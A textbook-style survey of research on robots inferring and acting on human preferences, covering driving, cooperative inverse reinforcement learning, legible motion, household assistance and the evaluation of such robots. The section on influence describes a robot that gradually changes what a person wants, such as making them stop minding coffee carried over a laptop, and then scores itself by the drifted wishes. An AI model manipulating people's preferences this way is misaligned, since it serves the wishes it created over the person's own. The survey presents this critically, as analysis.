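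Drivers in neighbouring cars usually have different goals. A self-driving car that treats them as moving obstacles keeps out of their way, and it may never manage to merge. The *best-response* model instead assumes that the other driver takes the car's plan as fixed and does what is best for themselves:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The car predicts the driver's response to each of its possible plans, then picks the plan that works out best for the car. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) learned the driver's reward R_H from demonstrations. Without being programmed to do so, the resulting car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. In tests with people in a driving simulator, the car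 earned significantly more reward than one that treated drivers as obstacles.

The model assumes that the driver knows what the car is about to do. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a difficult merge in which a car that planned around its influence on the other driver drove aggressively and caused a collision. A real driver may not make room in advance for a move they don't expect. The car's behaviour also depended on how predictable the model assumed the driver was. The car overtook with a rationality parameter of 1 but stayed behind with values below 0.3.

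Drivers may also make choices that aren't best for them. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) describes an experiment in which drivers could stop at a traffic light or try to get through. When the light rarely turned red, trying to get through was the better choice on average, but people preferred to stop. A model that allowed for misjudged risks predicted this behavior significantly better than the noisy-rational model (p < 0.001), which treats errors as random.

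A car can also predict another driver's response correctly and still inconvenience them. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a penalty for inconvenience, measured by how much worse the other driver's best possible outcome is than it would have been in the situation that suited them best. Suppose that merging saves the car 3 seconds and delays the other driver by 5. If the car gives the driver's time the same weight as its own, it waits. If it gives the driver's time half that weight, the penalty is 2.5, so it merges.

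In a virtual-reality experiment in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), people met self-driving cars at intersections where it was unclear who should go first. They had better experiences with a car that responded to their behaviour than with cars that always yielded or never did. The earlier result measured the car's reward, so it shows that the car could influence drivers but not whether they minded. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes also measuring how safe the people in surrounding cars feel, what they think of the car's driving, and how hard they have to work, with encounters between two human drivers as the baseline.

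### A game in which only the person knows the reward

In Dragan's three models, the person responds to the robot but doesn't try to teach it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a game in which teaching pays. It has these rules:

- The person and the robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, both their actions, and the person's wishes θ.
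- The person knows θ. The robot knows only how probable each value was at the start.
- Both partners see the state and each other's actions.
- The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

Sharing a reward means that the robot tries to get the person what they want, rather than copying their desires. If somebody wants coffee in the morning, the robot's goal should be for that person to have coffee, not to drink coffee itself. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for either.

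Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show how this changes a demonstration. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. While the robot watches, the person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples. A robot that assumes the person is working for themselves concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they value both equally.

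| Person makes | Worth of person's items | Robot makes | Worth of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 from their own output and gains 4.10 from the robot's. The two choices are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The same argument for paperclips sets an upper limit of 51/92, so the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Someone who considered only their own output would never prefer one of each, and would be indifferent only at θ = 0.5.

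The same thing can happen in the earlier example of the coffee cup and the three paths past the laptop. A person who cares about both the path's length and its nearness to the laptop would choose path B for themselves. But demonstrating the wide detour, C, raises the robot's probability that the laptop matters to 0.73, compared with 0.60 for B. If teaching the robot that the laptop matters is worth one longer trip, the person should demonstrate C.

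### Solving the game, and what teaching achieved

Games in which partners have private information are normally extremely hard to solve. In this game, only the person has private information, and that information is just θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this makes the game equivalent to a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

A coordinator who doesn't know θ can plan for both partners. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The person looks up their own θ and acts, and the coordinator learns about θ from the action. The hidden state combines the world state and θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. There is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so neither partner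 needs to track the whole history.

But the coordinator must choose from a huge number of rules. If the person has three actions and θ has 10 possible values, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that the person has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Its method also no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational. In the larger problems that could then be solved, the person taught, and the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching and earned more reward for the person.

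A more basic difficulty is that the solution is a pair of policies, one for the robot and one for the person. A designer can install only the robot's, and the person may not know theirs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a version in which only the person departs from ordinary practice. On a simulated grid with areas of high and low reward, a simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot continued alone from a random position. It inferred the reward with the maximum-entropy method, which doesn't allow for teaching. An "expert" demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. A "teacher" chose the path ξ with the highest value of:

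θ · f(ξ) − η‖f_θ − f(ξ)‖²

The first term is the path's reward. In the second, f_θ stands for the feature totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much the demonstrator cares about being understood. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teacher visited both good areas.

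Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did significantly better after teaching than after expert demonstrations, whether the reward had three features or 10 (p < 0.0001). Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate value for the rationality parameter. Very low values make any demonstration uninformative, and at very high values the robot expected the same path under many different rewards, so a demonstration could not distinguish between them. The teaching demonstrations were computed from the robot's own learning method, so the experiment shows how much good teaching could help, not how well people teach.

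### When the robot expects a lesson

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) argue that a robot's interpreting people's behaviour as teaching can backfire, even when people do teach. They call a person who simply does the task well *literal*, and one who chooses actions to inform the robot *pedagogic*. A literal robot assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one.

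In one example, a robot knows it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.50 that the grass is allowed and then sees somebody take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability to 0.33. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to 0, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just walking to the door, the pedagogic robot may now be certain of something false.

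Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the matching robots, and U for the reward that the pair achieves:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has three steps. First, R₁ is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with one as R₀ does. Second, the proof assumes that a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would, because the pedagogic person is trying to help that robot. Third, R₀ is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with one as R₁ does.

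A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. But which robot is better to build also depends on how people actually behave. For example, payoffs of 100, 80, 75 and 74 satisfy the ranking, and with those payoffs a pedagogic robot would do better on average if more than about 5% of people taught.

Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each participant moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per tile, which gave eight possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents. The experiment had two conditions. In the literal condition, participants were paid only for their own points. In the pedagogic condition, participants were told that somebody else would learn from their route, and they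 also received that learner's points. Participants in the pedagogic condition often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot inferred the reward less accurately from literal people than the literal robot did from people who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant. In simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as modeled, the pedagogic robot was more accurate.

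One explanation is that many of the would-be teachers weren't teaching in the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

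A better model of people doesn't necessarily help a robot infer what they want. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted people's actions far better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve.

They use a small example to show how this can happen. Suppose there are two types of people, with one action that both types take and others that only one type takes. Those other actions immediately identify a person's type, so only the shared action makes inference difficult. A model can therefore predict well by getting the frequencies of the unambiguous actions right, yet be poor at inferring a person's type from the shared action. A builder who wants the robot to learn what people want should test how well the model infers that, instead of choosing the model that best predicts what people do.

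I find the evidence for a literal robot persuasive as a starting point, though it comes from one simple game. It also fits the teaching result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the robot was literal and only the simulated person taught. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach. A robot that makes simple, consistent inferences may be easier for people to understand.

### Showing the person what the robot is doing

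People can teach or cooperate more easily if they know what the robot is trying to do. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa call a movement *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand bottle of two. The direct path is more predictable, but a path that first swings out to the right is more legible, because it would be a strange way to reach the left-hand bottle.

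The calculation is the one a robot uses to infer a person's goal from a reach, with the roles reversed. The robot assumes that the observer compares how far out of its way each goal would have taken it, and scores its movement ξ by:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G | ξ up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G is the robot's true goal, and f(t) gives more weight to earlier moments. Suppose an observer looks at three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1. If the observer gives the right-hand bottle probabilities of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95 along the direct path, that path scores 0.67. If the probabilities along the wider path are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.98, it scores 0.84.

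The robot starts from the direct path and keeps adjusting it to raise the score. With two goals, the score can keep rising as the path bends further away, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how inefficient the movement could be. To find the right limit, they recruited 320 people online and analysed 297 responses. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they felt sure which one it was heading for. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came.

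Paths with a cap of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the direct path (p ≤ 0.001). Legibility was highest at 40 and then levelled off, although the researchers had expected it to fall. But the individual answers showed that with the widest path, which had a cap of 320, people either guessed at the start or waited until the end. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a movement and then had to answer. Their confidence, adjusted for wrong answers, was higher at 40 than for either the direct or the widest path. People who saw very indirect paths were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

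Some exaggeration therefore helps, but too much confuses people, and the best amount for a dot on a screen won't be the best for an arm carrying hot coffee. The person also has to see the movement. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni plan paths for robot waiters so that a particular customer can see the part of the movement that reveals the robot's goal.

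For a job with several steps, the robot can choose a first step that makes the rest of its plan obvious. If it has to visit several points, starting with an outlying one may lengthen the route but leave only one sensible order for the others. Dragan reports that people found it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way.

### When the user reacts to the help

People also rearrange their work around a robot, which a test on recorded behaviour can't capture. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, measured how much difference this adaptation makes for household robots that act without being asked. Such a robot might learn that somebody usually has cereal at eight and put the bowl out beforehand.

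The usual test replays a record of what a person did and checks whether the robot's actions match it. In a real home, a robot that puts a bowl in the wrong place changes the situation for its next decision. The person may move the bowl back, eat at the counter instead, or use the time they saved for something else. If the robot then trains on what the person did, it learns from behavior that its own mistakes have changed.

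Patel and Chernova built a *closed-loop* test, in which the user reacts to the robot. They took several weeks of routines for three simulated households from an existing dataset. When the robot moved an object unexpectedly, a language model, gpt-4o-mini, played the user. The model received the day's events and the user's plans for the next two hours, then chose whether to accept the change, undo it or move the object somewhere else. They also used a simpler scripted user that fetched each object from wherever the robot had left it and carried on as planned.

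The researchers tested two existing methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which predict where a person will next move objects so that the robot can move them there first. The robots retrained every five days on everything that had happened so far. The researchers scored the robots' moves with F1, which is 1 if a robot makes every useful move and no wrong ones, and approaches 0 if almost none of its moves help.

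| Method | F1, recorded behaviour | F1, language-model user | F1, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | 0.296 |

The method that scored higher on recorded behaviour almost completely failed with the language-model user. It did slightly better than SLaTe-PRO with the scripted user, so the ranking depends on how the simulated user behaves. With both users, it did much worse than it had on recorded behaviour.

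Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, infers goals instead of predicting actions directly:

1. A language model groups past actions into goals, such as making a cereal breakfast.
2. For each goal, the robot learns a graph of the order in which the person usually moves things.
3. A particle filter infers which goals the person is pursuing now, and a neural network predicts which will come next and when.
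4. The robot acts on predictions that are confident enough, if the timing is right and the person has tended to accept similar help. It doesn't immediately repeat a move that the person has just rejected.

This structure helps when the person adapts. If the robot has already put out the bowl, the goal is still breakfast and the remaining steps are still useful.

The figures in the next table are percentages of the actions the user would have taken without a robot. "Saved" is the actions the robot spared the user, minus those the user took to undo its work. "Disturbed" is the planned actions the user had to change because the robot had put something in the wrong place. The *oracle* knows what the user will do and acts one time step ahead.

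| Method | Saved, language-model user | Disturbed, language-model user | Saved, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Language model choosing the moves | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% |

With STREAK, the language-model user had to do far more work than with no robot. GAP saved about 40% as much as the oracle. Even the oracle couldn't save every action, because it couldn't preempt several moves in the same time step.

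Retraining can make a robot worse if its own errors enter the data, but discarding the moves that people rejected also made it worse with the scripted user. This filtering reduced the actions saved by 14.3 percentage points and increased those disturbed by 19.1. Patel and Chernova suggest that the filtered data no longer resembled the household, which still contained the robot's mistakes.

The users were all simulated by gpt-4o-mini, which may undo a robot's work much more or much less readily than a person would. GAP also had an advantage because its developers designed it for this kind of test, whereas the older methods came from work on recorded behaviour. The figures of 17.7% and 44.4% are therefore poor forecasts for a real home. There is stronger support for the finding that a robot can look competent on recordings and still make work for anyone who reacts to it.

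The simulated users could change how they reached their goals, but the goals themselves stayed the same, except that users occasionally started one early. A real person who no longer has to make breakfast might take up something new, or might get used to eating cereal.

### When influence changes what people want

Sometimes the robot has a good reason to change a person's plan. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a person steering an assistive arm towards the left of two bottles when it would be better to start with the right one, perhaps because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. The robot moves straight ahead, between the two, and checks whether the person starts to steer right or keeps steering left.

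The robot estimates the person's *adaptability*, the probability that they will switch to a plan the robot has shown them. Suppose that at each step an adaptable person has an 80% chance of following the robot's lead and a stubborn person has a 10% chance, and the robot initially considers both types equally likely. If the person follows, the probability that they are adaptable rises to 0.89, and the robot guides them to the right-hand bottle. If they keep pushing left, it falls to 0.18, and the robot goes left.

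In experiments, teams performed significantly better with this approach than with a robot that always followed the person's preference, and people trusted the two robots about equally. A robot that always went to the better bottle performed best by definition, but people trusted it less.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also model people who change their reward function, not just their plan. After each of the robot's actions, the person has some probability of adopting the robot's reward function in place of their own. A robot that plans with this model can act specifically to teach the person, and may even fail on purpose to show them why their approach doesn't work. In a table-clearing task, the model captured how people's behaviour changed over time.

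Influence of this kind is reasonable if the robot has information the person lacks and the person would agree once they had it. But the same calculation can lead the robot to influence the person when the robot is wrong about what matters. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that θ never changes.

The three paths past the laptop show what can go wrong if θ does change. Under weights of (2, 2) on length and nearness, the best path is B, with a cost of 3.2. If the robot keeps carrying coffee over the laptop until the person stops minding, their weights may drift to (2, 0), which lowers the cost of path A to 2.0. Measured by the person's current wishes, the robot's result has improved from 3.2 to 2.0. Measured by their original wishes, A has a cost of 4.0, so they are worse off. This can happen without any intention to manipulate people, as long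 as the robot's model allows their wishes to change and its objective counts the new wishes as if they had always been there.

A designer can remove that incentive by having the robot score its plans by the wishes the person had before it began to influence them. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a robot that held them to last month's wishes would be exasperating. I would count a change of mind immediately if the person states it, but not if the robot infers it only because they stopped objecting. Someone who stops pushing the arm away from the laptop may have given up rather than changed their mind.

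The robot can often avoid the problem by explaining itself. Saying "the right-hand bottle is heavier" gives the person a reason they can reject, whereas drifting to the right puts pressure on their hand. A builder can also check which bottle people choose when the robot isn't guiding them. If they go back to the left-hand bottle, they were only giving way to the robot. If they pick the right-hand one and mention its weight, they have learned something. If they pick it but can't explain why, the robot may have changed what they want, and a builder can't tell from a higher team score whether that change was an improvement.

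## Testing the inference and diagnosing its errors

A robot's builders cannot directly check its inferences about what a person wants, because they have no record of that person's wishes. They can test whether the robot predicts the person's behaviour, but a robot can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what the person wants.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a robot cannot determine what a person wants from behavior alone. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy, π = p(R). The robot sees only π and has to infer R, but every reward function is compatible with π, because there is always a planner that ignores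 the reward and carries out π.

Suppose somebody always takes path B around the laptop. They may have weights of (2, 2) on length and nearness and always pick the lowest-cost path. Or they may like long paths and being near the laptop, with weights of (−2, −2), but always pick the highest-cost path. If a chair lengthens B to 1.6, both people switch to the wide detour, C. No other scene would separate them either, because reversing both the wishes and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The robot can predict both people perfectly, but when it carries its own cup past the chair, it should take C for the first person and go straight over the laptop for the second.

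More varied demonstrations can reduce ambiguity about a rational person's reward function, but they don't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe. They also show that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the reversed one, although a person who always picks the worst option sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. The reversed explanation needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Some empty explanations are even simpler than a realistic one. For example, the person may want nothing and just carry out π, or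 may get a point for whatever they do at each moment. A realistic account has to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine.

Some parts of this argument are weaker than others. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character. The claim that realistic accounts are much more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. But the reversed explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture, and is enough to defeat a robot that relies on simplicity.

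### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the options

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and propose giving robots a small set of them.

In the coffee example, assuming that people choose what they like more often than what they dislike is enough to rule out the reversed explanation. The noisy-rational model already includes this assumption, because β is never negative. Separating a habit from a wish requires a further assumption, perhaps that people act on their wishes more reliably when they have time to think. A builder could then treat unhurried trips as the best evidence of what the person wants, and use hurried trips to learn about the person's errors. Having the robot discover people's biases for itself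 is much harder. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Rohin Shah and others tried to learn biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

Evidence other than the behaviour itself also helps. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if he holds four tens, and she calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has them. The call fits both wishes, even though they are opposites. Somebody who could see how Alice reached her decision would know whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner.

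A robot usually can't observe what its partner wants, but it can ask them. If the person carries a cup over the laptop and then says "I wasn't thinking", the robot gets evidence that it couldn't get from the movement alone. It still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, which is much safer than assuming that they mostly do what they want. But people can misreport their own habits, like the passengers who failed to recognise their own driving.

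### Which errors in the human model do damage

Every robot's model of people is partly wrong, so a builder needs to know which errors matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) answered this for a robot with unlimited data. They count an error as harmless if the robot still infers a reward under which the same behaviour is best. By this standard, no error is harmless for a robot that assumes perfect choices. For a robot that uses the noisy-rational model, any pattern of mistakes is harmless as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If that robot must also correctly rank all the worse ways of behaving, only a wrong β is harmless.

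Suppose somebody with weights of (2, 2) is often in a hurry, and takes path A over the laptop 35% of the time, B 40% and C 25%. Under the noisy-rational model with β = 1, those figures would be 21%, 47% and 32%. Fitting the model to the person's choices gives weights of about (1.4, 0.8). B is still the best path under these weights, so the robot chooses correctly in this scene. But when the chair lengthens B to 1.6, a robot using the fitted weights goes straight over the laptop, although the detour is better under the person's own weights. If the person were in such a hurry that they took A most often, the robot would choose A even without the chair.

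An error in β does less harm when the person really does choose noisily and the robot has plenty of data, because it only rescales the weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a limit on how far the person's behaviour then falls short of what the robot's model counts as ideal:

shortfall ≤ K × (β_person / β_assumed − 1)²

K depends on the task and the true reward. The loss is at most 0.01K for a mismatch of 10% and 0.25K for a mismatch of 50%. These bounds are compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' warning about overestimating β, which concerns cases where the robot takes an actual mistake as strong evidence.

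Other errors can be much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both functions rank all behaviour identically, to 1. They studied errors in the *discount factor*, which sets how much less a reward is worth if it comes one step later. They could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions have almost nothing in common, however small the error. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about what actions do.

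Reward shaping explains how a tiny error in the discount factor can matter so much. A bonus for progress towards the tray can cancel out over a whole trip, but with discounting it does so for only one discount factor. If the robot's discount factor is off by 0.001, each step leaves a remainder of 0.001 times the potential used to compute the bonus. With a potential of 1,000, that is one point per step, which could easily outweigh the laptop.

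These are worst cases over every conceivable reward function. A cost function with three sensible weights leaves little room for a hidden bonus of that size. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate reward functions may avoid the problem, provided the true one is still among them.

### When a better model of people helps

Hong and colleagues also begin with a case where a small error in the robot's model of a person leads to a wrong inference. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the robot has to infer whether they prefer low numbers or high ones. The person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that somebody who prefers low numbers greatly overvalues a tiny range next to 1. If the robot sees only that such a person chose 1, it infers that they prefer high numbers. The model is wrong over such a small range that hardly any test would detect the error.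 But the example is contrived, because the person departs from the model in exactly the range the robot happened to observe.

For better-behaved cases, Hong and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̂ denotes the inferred weights and θ* the true ones. D measures how much the robot's model of the person differs from the person's actual behaviour, averaged over the situations they meet. The constant c describes how sharply behaviour responds to the weights. If c is 0.1 and D is 0.01, the typical error in the weights is at most about 0.45. Improving the human model enough to halve D lowers this limit to about 0.32.

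The limit depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises, it must not become attractive again as the weight rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple grid where the condition fails, because going up is the best move if a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

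They then tested the idea on a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad and the robot has to infer where the pad is. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and gradually mixed its behaviour into the robot's model of the player, which had assumed near-perfect play. The robot's error fell as its model improved, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, and the network treated all ten players as a single player.

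Skalse and Abate object that two sets of weights can be close together and still rank behaviour in opposite ways, as weights of 0.01 and −0.01 do. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. Their result is still a better guide than the worst cases for a robot with a short list of sensible features. But a builder can't use it to calculate the error for a particular person, because nobody knows D or c.

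The kind of mistake the robot assumes people make seems to matter more than how many they make. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating every person as noisy-rational harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a better one was too many steps away for them to consider. The robot concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good. More data wouldn't have corrected this. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, a wrong model can imply a well-defined reward that isn't the person's own.

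### Keeping a distance when the model fails

A robot can detect that its model is failing before anybody knows why. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) consider a small drone flying through a room where somebody is walking. The person swerves around a coffee spill that isn't in the drone's model. A drone with a fixed high β keeps predicting that the person will turn straight back towards their destination, and it may fly into their path.

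Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its model. The robot keeps probabilities for about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after each step the person takes. Unexpected steps shift the belief towards low values. The predictions then spread out over more of the room, and the robot has to keep further away from the person. The robot also evens out its belief slightly between observations, so old evidence counts for less and confidence can recover.

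Suppose the person can step straight ahead, to the side or backwards, with extra costs of 0, 1 and 2. The robot gives a probability of 0.99 to β = 5 and 0.01 to β = 0.1. The table shows the probability that the person's next step will be to the side:

| | β fixed at 5 | β updated |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sidestep | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| After one sidestep | 0.7% | 12% |
| After two sidesteps | 0.7% | 32% |

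Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any plan with a collision probability above 1%. In the example, after two sidesteps, a robot with a fixed β would still accept a plan to fly past on that side, while one that updates β would not. The planner also allows for wind pushing the drone off its path, using a guaranteed limit on how far it can stray.

If the method's predictions cover the whole corridor, the robot may be unable to move, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable. A low β also treats the person as wandering at random, which doesn't fit somebody walking briskly to a place that isn't on the robot's list. The method also assumes that people don't react to the robot. This assumption is cautious if people would get out of the robot's way, but less so if they might step towards it by mistake.

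Early versions were slow to compute, so robots had to move slowly and could deal with at most two people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate many possible walks at once on a graphics processor, each starting with a goal and a β drawn from the robot's belief. The robot can therefore allow for both a shopper who turns away from the milk to fetch bread and one who has stopped to check their phone. It updates its predictions 125 times a second, and the researchers demonstrated it among several people.

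Robots can also be made safer without inferring people's goals. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo, to draw regions that should contain a person's joints. The median region was 7.6 times smaller than that of a standard industrial model, which allows for people moving at up to 2 metres a second. In 265 billion simulated placements of recorded people around a robot, the method had four critical failures. But recorded people don't respond to the robot, so the test doesn't measure how often the method fails when someone does, for example by lunging to catch a cup.

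### Measuring whether the robot helped

*Goal accuracy* is how often the robot's best guess is right. It is easy to calculate and useful for finding bugs, but it gives equal weight to early and late guesses, and to harmless and dangerous errors. The *time of the last wrong guess* shows when the robot settled on the right goal. But a single late mistake can ruin this score, and settling early isn't always necessary. Ghose and colleagues' planner was often still guessing wrongly halfway through a recipe, yet it wasted less than one step.

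To measure help directly, Freedman, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, compare the cost of a task with and without the robot:

helpfulness = cost for the person alone − cost with the robot

In their example, a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone and six with a robot, so the robot's helpfulness is 3, or 33% of the original nine steps. If an ideal partner could have reduced the number to five, the robot achieved three quarters of the possible reduction. Helpfulness is negative if the person needs more steps with the robot than alone.

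The answer depends on which costs count. If only the person's effort counts, the best robot takes over the whole job, even if the person enjoys baking. If the person can't do the task alone, for example because they can't lift a spoon, the cost without the robot is infinite and the formula is no help. A builder would then have to compare the robot with another robot or a human carer.

A more accurate robot can easily be less helpful. Here are three invented versions of a kitchen robot, each tested on 100 meals:

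| | Original | Waits for more evidence | Retrained on more recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 80 | 95 | 90 |
| Steps saved by each correct guess | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Steps added by each wrong guess | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Total steps saved | 200 | 85 | 120 |

The version that waits is usually right, but by then the person has done most of the work. The retrained version makes half as many mistakes as the original, but its mistakes are more serious, such as mixing the wrong ingredients. Ranking the versions by accuracy alone would put the original last and hide these drawbacks.

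The extra work a robot creates for people therefore needs to be reported separately. An average can hide it, and so can a test on recorded behaviour, because nobody in the test has to undo the robot's mistakes. Time is also hard to capture in a single figure. Freedman and colleagues list the total time, the time people spend waiting, the robot's delay before it responds, and how much people have to tell it. A robot can improve one of these while making another worse, for example by giving the person orders so that the task finishes sooner.

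Ratings capture things that step counts miss, but they don't show whether the inference was right. People who steered a robot arm with Javdani and colleagues' method were faster but felt less in control. An overall workload score can also hide a trade-off, as it did for Hu and colleagues' three ways of teaching a robot.

Studies that assign participants a preference, as Bajcsy and colleagues' did, can't show whether a robot learns what people privately want. To test that, a builder can let people teach the robot their own wishes and then ask them to choose between two plans for a scene that is new to the robot, one based on the inferred cost function and the other on its closest alternative. The two plans have to differ in that scene. If people choose the robot's plan no more often than the alternative, the robot hasn't learned anything useful about that difference.

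### Diagnosing what went wrong

| What the tester sees | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep correcting the robot, and no set of weights explains the corrections | A missing feature | Change one thing in the scene, such as whether the cup has a lid, and see if the corrections change | Ask what matters, add the feature and refit the weights |
| The person's movement fits every listed goal badly, but the robot is confident of one | A missing goal | Check the best score before rescaling, and have somebody reach for an unlisted object | Add "something else" to the list, and ask or keep clear when it becomes likely |
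| The robot is often wrong when it reports a high probability | Overconfidence, from a β that is too high or evidence counted twice | Group past guesses by their stated probability and count how many were right | Lower β or estimate it during the task, and exclude the robot's own actions from the evidence |
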